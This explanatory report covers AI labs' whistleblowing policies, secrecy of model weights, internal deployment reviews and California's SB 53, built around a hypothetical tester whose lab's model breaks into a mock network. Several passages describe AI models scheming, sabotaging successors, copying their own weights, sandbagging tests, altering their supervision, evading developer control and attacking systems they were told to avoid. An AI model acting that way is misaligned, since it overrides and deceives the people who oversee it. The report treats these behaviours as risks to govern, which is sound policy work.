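OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. She then discusses her findings with human resources and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI doesn't explain who that manager would be if the complaint concerned a senior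 executive. It promises the reporter an update within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances. In cases such as retaliation or harassment, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. But an employee can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts, and they may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance will tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over.

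OpenAI writes that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers have to find out whether the right decision-makers have enough information, so they could close a case without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

It makes sense to treat the two kinds of report differently. An investigator can check alleged misconduct against a rule, but whether a model's monitoring is good enough is a technical judgment on which competent people disagree, and a compliance officer should not overrule them. This doesn't explain why OpenAI gives deadlines only for misconduct, since a dangerous model that is already running is at least as urgent as a fraudulent expense claim.

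OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. It says that if they did, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. That is true, but well-meaning colleagues can still be wrong after a long debate, especially if they all relied on the same flawed test.

OpenAI's policy defines retaliation to include dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment, such as isolating someone for raising a concern. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without some exclusion, nobody who had made a report could receive a bad review, but a manager who was punishing someone for a report would give the same explanation. The policy protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct. It doesn't mention people who refuse to work on a project because they think it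 is too dangerous, when the project breaks no rule.

OpenAI's policy lets staff report to outside authorities, including the SEC, Congress and the hotline of California's attorney general, without telling the company. These authorities do not include journalists or independent evaluators. OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. It cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed three employees in October 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, partly because of the technology's importance to US national security.

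OpenAI acknowledges in its appendix that EU law may also protect employees in the European Union who go to the media or a civil society group. This protection may apply if they have already reported the problem without getting appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if they reasonably believe that an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone would destroy the evidence. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin could therefore have different options from a colleague in San Francisco with the same finding.

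The new policy drops the old one's request that staff not investigate for themselves, which helps an engineer who needs to rerun a test. But it also removes the ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. OpenAI now explains that it has no access to the Integrity Line's metadata, so it can't trace a reporter that way, but a manager could still guess who she is from what she wrote.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

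The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy with help from outside experts, including the convenor of the international standard on whistleblowing systems, and sent OpenAI its recommendations. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary assessment, found that the new version significantly or partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. AIWI counted partial and significant improvements together, so the figure doesn't measure how much the policy improved.

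AIWI welcomed the policy's deadlines, its separate category for safety concerns and the larger role for Compliance, which reduces the legal team's control. It called the policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company, though only one other had published anything comparable.

It also found serious gaps. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no right of appeal and no direct route to the board's committee. OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from the lawyers and executives, and it doesn't publish how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. It also doesn't commit to the monthly updates that AIWI says California law requires during an investigation. AIWI concedes that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down.

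A promise in a company policy may also be hard to enforce in court. Employment terms at American technology companies usually allow dismissal at any time, and AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless it explicitly does so. Some statutes provide partial protection, but a federal bill on AI whistleblowers was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

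### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI's revision. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it partial because it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handled other misconduct, including ordinary violations of the law, under policies it had not made public.

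Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX. The policy is written for employees and board members, but AIWI thought that research partners and evaluation organisations could probably use the channel too. If so, an embedded evaluator who noticed a breach could report it there.

Employees' reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. He understands the technology and can act immediately, which a compliance officer can't. But he is also one of two people who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, so an employee who thinks a Risk Report was wrong may be complaining to the person who approved it. The December policy sent complaints about Kaplan himself to Anthropic's president. The scaling policy that took effect in July 2026 requires such complaints to reach a director, which is a somewhat stronger safeguard.

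The narrow scope of Anthropic's anonymous line is a bigger problem. In July 2026 Anthropic listed three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and a line for possible breaches of its scaling policy. It described only the last as anonymous. An engineer who thought a model was too dangerous but knew of no broken commitment could use the anonymous line at OpenAI, but at Anthropic she would apparently have to raise the matter in the forum or with a manager.

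Anthropic also made this line less useful when it weakened the scaling policy in February 2026. Once a firm requirement becomes a recommendation, ignoring it is no longer a breach that an employee can report.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on measuring results, promising to check compliance with its reporting policy through continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI said no other leading AI company had publicly promised this, but it did not yet know what Anthropic would measure or whether the company would publish the results. AIWI was also unsure of the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects employees who raise these concerns internally.

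AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. The praise is a little generous, since California had enacted SB 53, which includes whistleblower provisions, about three months earlier, and AIWI had been campaigning for publication since the summer.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI launched that campaign, Publish Your Policies, at an event on Capitol Hill in July 2025. Its backers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Transparency International, according to wallstreet-online's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

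AIWI asks for two levels of openness. At Level 1 a company publishes its reporting policy, including who may report, who investigates and how long it takes. At Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, and how many people left the company after reporting. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing a reporting policy because it contains procedures and no trade secrets.

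AIWI accepts that managers' behaviour matters more than the policy document, which is why it asks for Level 2. The request isn't unusual, since a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. These statistics need careful interpretation, because a lab that received no reports in a year might have no problems, or its staff might not trust the system.

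By December 2026 OpenAI had published a general reporting policy and Anthropic had published a narrower one. The latest dated count of the other companies is AIWI's from January, when xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. The previous month, AIWI had also listed Mistral, a French company, as not having published its policy.

These companies do publish parts of their policies on reporting concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed eight companies in November 2025. Google's public code of conduct lists ways to report concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta's code mentions a separate whistleblower policy, but the Institute could not find it. xAI says its employees can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. The Institute found no public whistleblower policy at the Chinese companies DeepSeek,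 Z.ai and Alibaba.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute also grades whistleblowing policies, scoring each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*, 2025). The November scores predate OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies, so they are based on OpenAI's 2024 policy and what Anthropic had disclosed before it published one.

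| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Alibaba scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

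The order of the top three means very little because it depends on how the criteria are weighted. The overall score averages the five groups, so the four criteria on AI safety count as much as the eight on reporting channels. If all 29 criteria counted equally, OpenAI would come first with 5.2, followed by Google with 5.1 and Anthropic with 5.0. The low scores for investigation are more informative because they are similar at every company. None of the eight companies scored above 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days or for letting a reporter appeal. OpenAI has since set a two-day target for misconduct reports, but it still offers no appeal.

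The scores also depend on how much a company tells the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind scored 1.54 in the July 2025 edition. Four months later Google scored 4.9 without publishing a policy, after giving the Institute details in a survey. The July edition also gave ISO 37002, the international standard on whistleblowing systems, a score of 8.35.

The survey answers show why outsiders need the policies themselves. The Future of Life Institute asked whether companies protect staff who disclose to outside parties such as regulators, journalists and civil society groups. OpenAI answered "Full", but its note mentioned only government agencies, as did its policy at the time. The Institute still gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. It was stricter with Google. Google claimed to acknowledge reports within seven days and resolve them within 90, but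 it scored 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for keeping the people who filed reports informed.

One question was about the silencing clauses that had started the dispute. OpenAI said it used non-disparagement clauses only when they bound both the company and the employee. Its confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public statements, but not internal reports or reports to regulators. Google also said its clauses limited only public disclosure. Anthropic said its agreements contained no restrictions that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.

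### What staff know and what they fear

A good reporting policy is little use to employees who haven't heard of it or don't trust it. The evidence comes mainly from AIWI's interviews and anonymous survey of AI company insiders. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking how the reporting system worked. Another expected that using it would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

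AIWI gives no sample size for the survey, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers. The answers are still useful examples of how a channel can fail. For instance, if managers learn who has taken the training, some employees will avoid it. A lab could survey its staff anonymously to find out how many feel this way, and publishing the result would be part of Level 2.

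Figures from outside AI suggest that the fear is reasonable. In its article on Anthropic, AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Most people report internally first, so they would account for most cases even if doing so carried no extra risk. Among successful tipsters, the SEC found that 75% had reported internally first. If the same was true of all reporters, those who went to their employer first were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC.

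This estimate is rough because the two percentages describe different groups of people. Part of the gap probably exists because a company can't punish a tipster it doesn't know about. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially if the company's lawyers handle the reports. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer first.

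Following that advice can delay a fix, because a regulator may take months to understand a problem that a colleague could fix in an afternoon. Transformer's reporter says almost all the whistleblowers he has worked with had tried an official internal channel without success before they came to the press. If that is typical, a company that handles internal reports well should have fewer leaks.

### Ruth uses OpenAI's policy

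Suppose Ruth's lab has adopted OpenAI's 2026 policy, but her manager still sees no reason to stop colleagues from using the model that broke into her test network.

Ruth first needs to know whether anyone has broken a rule. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use. If a colleague knowingly skipped that review, Ruth could report misconduct, and an investigator would have to establish what happened. If the reviewers approved the model and Ruth thinks they were wrong, she has an AI safety concern instead.

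She decides to report anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance can send her questions there without learning her name, which is an advantage for a technical complaint. But the experts need to know which checkpoint she tested and how it got in, and those details could identify her. If she leaves them out, the experts may not be able to tell whether she is right.

Compliance chooses which experts to consult, and the people who know most about the model may be the ones who approved its use. If the experts concluded that the right people had made the decision with enough information, Ruth would hear that the review was over, and her colleagues would go on using the model. If the experts agreed with her, Compliance could send the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, but the policy doesn't require it to.

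OpenAI expects its staff to respond to an automated alarm about a serious security breach within 30 minutes, but it sets no deadline for reviewing an engineer's warning that such a breach is likely, so the engineer can't predict how long the review will take.

If the review goes against her, Ruth can contact California's attorney general without telling her employer. She could also ask Compliance to look again, though she has no right to a second review. She should not take her logs to a journalist, or to an evaluator the company has not cleared to see them, because OpenAI would treat that as misconduct.

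Suppose her manager then works out that Ruth made the report and moves her off the testing team. She can complain of retaliation, which counts as misconduct. OpenAI would aim to acknowledge that complaint within two business days and update her within 30 days, although it never set a deadline for dealing with the model.

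## When the secret is a running model and not a document, 2025 to 2026

A confidentiality rule like OpenAI's covers both the design document Ruth read and the checkpoint she tested, but a lab can keep a checkpoint secret and still cause harm by running it.

### A design document and a checkpoint compared

In the table, the document describes a training method in enough detail for experts to follow, and the checkpoint comes from a capable model.

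| Question | Design document | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| What does a leak transfer? | Knowledge of a method | The ability itself, and probably much of the design |
| What does the recipient still need? | Experts, training data and a great deal of computing power | Suitable hardware and enough skill to run the model |
| Can it do harm while it stays secret? | Only if the lab builds from it | Yes, when someone at the lab runs it |
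| Can the lab recall or destroy it? | It can delete the files, but readers remember the ideas | Yes, while it controls every copy; no, after a leak |
| What can an insider show safely? | A general summary | Test scores, dates and the checkpoint's identity |
| Can an outsider test the claim? | Seldom, without building from the document | Yes, if the lab lets the outsider run the model |

The first two answers depend mostly on cost. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights from theft. It cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, and says using a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, a thief with the weights could generate roughly 150 million words for $1,000. The thief would also need the architecture, but RAND thinks they might infer it from the structure of the weights. Someone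 with only the design document would still have to pay for training.

A government that can afford to train its own models might still prefer to steal the document, because it could apply a good method to every later model, whereas a stolen checkpoint gets out of date. So the checkpoint is the more dangerous leak if the likely thief is a criminal gang, but this is less clear if it is a rival state.

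METR considers training less reversible than release, because a company can withdraw a released model, but the weights remain in storage, where thieves could steal them. The company could in principle delete the weights, but it would lose what it spent on training.

Deleting a checkpoint protects a secret better than deleting a document, because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers. An engineer who has read a short design document takes the main ideas with her when she changes jobs. If either a checkpoint or a document leaks, the lab can't get it back. RAND, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

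An insider can describe a checkpoint more safely than she can describe a design. If Ruth summarises the training method precisely enough to convince an expert, she may have given the expert the method. But she can report that the checkpoint broke into the mock network in seven out of ten attempts, and this won't help anyone else break in. She can also give the checkpoint's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. An investigator could use the hash to confirm that the lab had supplied the right checkpoint for a new test, and nobody could reconstruct the weights from the hash.

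An evaluator could then repeat her test by sending requests to the model, without receiving a copy. A design document is harder to check, because an expert could say whether the method looked promising but would have to train a model to find out whether it produced the dangerous skill.

Testing is better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. Suppose a model breaks in on 5% of attempts. An evaluator who runs 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no break-in (0.95^20), and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Stix and colleagues add that a model might deliberately underperform on a test, in which case even many attempts could mislead.

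### Secrets that are partly both

Training code is a document, but anyone with enough chips and data can run it without fully understanding it. A leak therefore removes much of the need for expertise but little of the cost of training. That cost may not protect a model for long, as OpenAI found when two students rebuilt GPT-2.

Fine-tuning data are the examples a lab uses to train a finished model further. They can't do anything alone, but someone could use them to train a model that anyone can download. A lab might have several thousand records of successful break-ins. If the best downloadable model is too weak to learn from them, a leak matters little. A year later a stronger model may be available, and the same file could be nearly as dangerous as a checkpoint. The lab would therefore have to reconsider how well it protects old data as other organisations release better models.

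Labs also keep versions of their models without the usual safeguards. Stix and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, which companies use for research and which comply with every request, including harmful ones. The public may have no access to this version even when the model is well known. A thief who stole it would gain much more than a customer gets, so a lab shouldn't relax its protection of the weights just because it has released the model.

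Architecture secrets describe a model's design, so they belong with documents, but they are harder to protect than the weights. RAND notes that many people need to know them, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run faster. They are also small enough for someone to memorize and take elsewhere. This may be why Anthropic lets staff discuss nearly everything about alignment risk with METR's embedded evaluators, but not the details of architecture.

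### The case for acting before release

Many safety frameworks focus on testing a model shortly before its public release. In January 2025 METR compared this to crash-testing cars, an approach that makes sense when a product mainly endangers its customers. It argued that a powerful model can endanger everyone else before it has any customers. A thief might steal the model, or an employee might misuse it in secret. The model might also pursue goals nobody gave it, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. A test just before release would come too late to prevent any of these.

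METR wanted labs to test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely inside the company, if not earlier. It also wanted them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to secure the weights of their existing models before developing more powerful ones. Labs would monitor internal use, publish their rules for deciding when to go ahead, and protect whistleblowers much better, so that outsiders could have some confidence that the rules were being followed.

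Three months later, Stix and colleagues argued that labs would probably start using models internally for longer before releasing them. A lab may earn more by having a model do its research than by selling access to it, and competitors can't study a model that stays inside the lab. They had little evidence that this had started. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. But testing also takes time, so neither delay shows that a lab was holding a model back for its own advantage.

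Stix and colleagues worried most about a lab using a model that schemes, or covertly pursues its own goals, to build the next model. The scheming model could plant flaws in its successor that nobody would look for. They also worried that a few people with exclusive use of a very capable model could gain enough power to threaten a government. Internal models might have permission to change company code, use large amounts of computing power or alter the systems meant to supervise them. They admitted that there was no public evidence about which permissions labs granted, so this part of their analysis is hypothetical.

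They proposed that a team inside each company test a model before colleagues could use it. An independent board of outside experts, or perhaps government officials, would read the team's report and decide whether to allow internal use. If the board agreed, it would write a policy on which staff could use the model and for what. It could also review everyday use of the model. Employees with access and a government agency would get a description of the model's abilities and safeguards.

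Other industries already have rules of this kind. In the United States, a company that wants to test an unregistered pesticide needs an experimental use permit and must submit the results of any appropriate earlier toxicity tests. This is a good precedent for reviewing a product before anyone sells it. But regulators have had decades to learn how to measure toxicity, and measuring whether a model schemes is much harder.

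OpenAI's November 2026 rule requires a review before internal use but does not give the decision to an independent board. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that AI rules mostly impose duties later, at external release, and that internal use produces none of the public complaints that often push companies to fix a released model.

### Objections on security and cost

One objection to openness about unreleased models is that thieves learn where to look. METR doesn't ask labs to announce every ability immediately, but it thinks the public should know enough to prepare. For example, people who know that a model can convincingly fake anything in a photograph can be more suspicious of the photographs they see. Stix and colleagues would give the public only an outline of the safeguards, partly because news of a powerful internal model might make competitors hurry.

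METR is more persuasive about abilities that people can protect themselves against. People who defend networks could do a lot with the news that Ruth's model can break into them, though ordinary readers could do little. Thieves presumably already suspect that the leading labs have the most capable models, so they would learn less from a general announcement than the public would.

The other objection is delay. If a lab makes a new checkpoint every week and a full evaluation takes two weeks, it can't fully evaluate each one before anybody uses it. Stix and colleagues reduce the burden with tripwires, which are thresholds a lab sets in advance, requiring extra precautions only when a model crosses them. A lab could run a short test on every checkpoint and a full evaluation when the score jumped or when staff wanted to give the model new permissions. It would miss some dangers, but engineers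 are more likely to follow a rule that lets them keep working.

### Protecting the weights

RAND describes five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker and each including the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that require more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keeping weights only on servers and tracking every copy |
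| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Letting staff use the model only through software that resists copying |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storing weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg writes that the SL5 Task Force has since been developing a standard that companies could adopt, and that security teams at the labs want better protection but try to avoid slowing development. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker made an informed guess that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. He stressed that no lab states its level publicly. If he was right, most labs then had weak protection against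 their own employees, because SL2 does not cover insiders. Stix and colleagues want at least SL4 by the time a model can replace a top AI researcher.

Some of these measures are possible because the weights are large. If hardware let only one megabyte per second leave the system, a thief would need about 23 days to remove a two-terabyte model. A thief could remove a 200-kilobyte design document in a fifth of a second, so even a limit that protects the model would not protect the method. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

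The experts also disagreed about whether the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, which some thought unnecessary or impractical. The number matters for dissent as well as theft, because if only 20 people had been able to use Ruth's model, only those 20 could have discovered what she discovered. RAND suggests software that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. A lab could then restrict copying to 20 people while hundreds of others continued to run the model and notice problems.

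None of this stops a model from misusing access the lab has given it. A lab at SL5 could still let an unreliable model edit its training code, so even a lab with good weight security has to decide what the model may do.

### The results without the model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They contained claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems. Mathematicians could read the proofs but not use the model.

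OpenAI had done this before on a smaller scale. In February it published attempts at ten research problems, which *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) attributes to an internal model. After hearing from experts, OpenAI said at least five were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in the summer, with proofs from an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success.

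In September OpenAI announced that a model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not identify them. Some mathematicians complained that they could not check a claim without a proof. OpenAI approached several about joining an advisory board, but they set up their own instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members can advise companies but have no power over them. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members take no pay and have accepted no limits on what they say publicly, apart from confidentiality requirements.

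AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks labs to publish significant results as soon as possible, with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, and the time and estimated cost. Labs should also say how they chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. But the group opposes testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use, and asks labs to stop.

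OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published estimates of computing power and the number of problems attempted, about 4,000. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 families and summarised the model's reasoning for ten of them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. But it did not name the model or publish the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. AGMAI had also wanted the papers in a repository that no lab controls. OpenAI put them in its own repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and said it was exploring community-run alternatives, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

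Readers could still check the proofs. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because someone had found a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Finding a sign error requires the proof and some mathematical skill, but not the model's weights. Lean can't show whether a result is new or important, so mathematicians still have to read the papers.

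Claims about the model itself are much harder to check. OpenAI said an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean a ChatGPT Pro customer could get the same results in three hours. Readers also can't work out a success rate from the published figures. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but one family may cover several problems, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

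Jim Portegies, a Dutch mathematician, told Scientific American that commercial interest makes companies keep key details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. A lab that publishes only results gets credit for the discovery while competitors learn little about how to repeat it. This benefits the lab commercially, and AGMAI specifically asked labs not to use mathematical results as marketing. Still, publishing only the results is better for mathematics than announcing 100 solutions and publishing none of them.

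This approach works less well for cyberattack research. Willison reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic published weaknesses in cryptography that it had found with Mythos Preview, after spending $100,000 on the work. Experts can check a weakness without using the model, just as they can check a proof. But an attacker may be able to exploit it, so a lab can't always publish it right away, as it could a proof about prime numbers. A lab should treat a serious flaw in real software like any other zero-day and warn the makers before publishing.

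### Strong cyber models for selected users

A lab can also release a model but reserve its most dangerous abilities for customers it trusts. OpenAI did this with Astra in September 2026. It said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests. The argument is that this lets people who protect networks find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Google DeepMind researchers, quoted by Stix and colleagues, propose similarly restricting models used inside a company to "vetted user groups and use cases".

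The weights stay on the lab's computers, as they did with GPT-3, so the lab can close a suspicious account. This stops the customer from using the model to find more flaws, but the customer still knows about those it has already found.

The restriction works only as well as the lab chooses who gets access, and outsiders usually can't see how it chooses. A company might reject an applicant because he seems dangerous or because he works for a competitor. Criminals could also steal a trusted customer's account or find a way around the public version's refusals. If both versions use the same weights, a thief who copied them could get the abilities withheld from ordinary customers.

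Unlike internal use, restricted release lets people outside the company discover problems. A bank that used the full version of Astra to test its own network might notice the model attacking a computer it had been told to leave alone. Whether anyone else heard about it would depend on the bank's contract with OpenAI. A lab that wants this benefit should let its selected customers report dangerous behaviour to a regulator or evaluator.

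### Access, records and the time for review

Anyone allowed to read a design document has, in effect, received a copy, so the lab has to limit who reads it, even though some of the people it excludes might have spotted a mistake. With a model, the lab can let people run it without letting them copy its weights. Hardly anyone needs to copy them. Ruth has to run the model to test it, and so does anyone who checks her work. The directors who decide what to do about the model need her results and the power to order another test.

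The lab also needs different records for a running model. They should show which checkpoint someone ran, what tools and permissions it had, and what it did, whereas for a document it is usually enough to know who opened it and where copies went. Without a record of the permissions, an investigator can't tell whether the model broke into a server or used access that a colleague had given it. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that protects the monitoring logs, which would make it harder for an intruder or a model to erase the evidence. The lab should also restrict who can read the full logs.

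One review before circulation may be enough for a document that nobody changes, but a model checkpoint can become more dangerous without changing. A model that only answers questions might be safe to use, but letting it run commands on company servers creates a new risk. A lab should therefore review a model before staff first use it for real work, and again whenever they want to give it significantly more access. The lab should also test the model again after further training.

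A lab can usually share test results more widely than the weights or the logs. If Ruth's lab announced her seven-in-ten result, network owners would learn that they should fix known weaknesses sooner, but attackers would still not know how the model got in. One exception is a result that singles out an overlooked technique as especially effective. A score can also mislead if readers don't know how many attempts the lab made or how much help the model had, so the lab should publish those too.

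If a lab accepts Ruth's finding and wants to delete the checkpoint so that nobody can steal it, an independent evaluator should test the checkpoint first. Deletion would make her test impossible to repeat, and if she had complained to a regulator, it would destroy the best evidence for her complaint. Until the evaluator has finished, the lab could remove staff access and keep one copy in isolated storage.

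## What the law protects when an AI employee speaks, 2025 to 2026

Ruth's employer might punish her for complaining to a regulator, and she may not be able to enforce a company policy in court. She needs her report to count as a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids her employer to punish her for making it. Whether it counts depends on where she works, what she reports and who receives it.

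### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. A chemist whose employer dumps solvent into a river can usually find a rule against it. An employee at an AI lab has more trouble finding one, because training a model that can break into networks is not in itself illegal, and neither is letting colleagues use it. In 2024, the Right to Warn signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections did not cover many of the risks that worried them.

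The United States has no single federal whistleblower law (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. Private employees are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. An engineer at a government agency who ran Ruth's test could therefore have protection that Ruth lacks.

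Tying protection to illegal acts lets courts decide whether a company broke a rule, which is easier than deciding whether a model is dangerous. It also lets employers learn the rules in advance. But legislatures write rules slowly, and people who test new models may discover a danger years before any rule covers it.

### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law aimed at this problem, in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*.

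SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. Ruth probably qualifies because she tests models for dangerous abilities, but a programmer in another department who saw one of those models break into a server probably wouldn't. The definition also leaves out contractors and embedded evaluators.

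Ruth can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

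- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it, so an unreleased checkpoint can qualify. The $1 billion in damage must come from a single incident, so it isn't enough for Ruth to expect ten separate break-ins costing $200 million each. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage. Ruth needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof, but a test on a mock network won't tell her much about the cost of a real attack. She would have a better case if the model had exploited software that thousands of companies run.

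SB 53 also protects Ruth if she reports a violation of the act itself, which doesn't require her to estimate any damage. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must follow their published safety frameworks, which have to describe how they review safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. If Ruth's lab promised such a review and her colleagues skipped it, the lab broke the law.

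This protection depends on what the lab's framework says. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep voluntary policies alongside the documents they use to comply with SB 53, and breaking a voluntary policy may not break the law. If the framework is vague, employees also have fewer violations to report.

### Who can receive the report, and what happens next

SB 53 lets Ruth report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although labs send that office their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can pass her report on to other agencies.

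Large developers must also provide an internal process for reporting anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company isn't required to share it with that person. This gives Ruth a route to the board that OpenAI's policy does not guarantee.

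An employee can use the anonymous process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter test. If her manager identified her and a court found her belief sincere but unreasonable, she could lose a retaliation claim.

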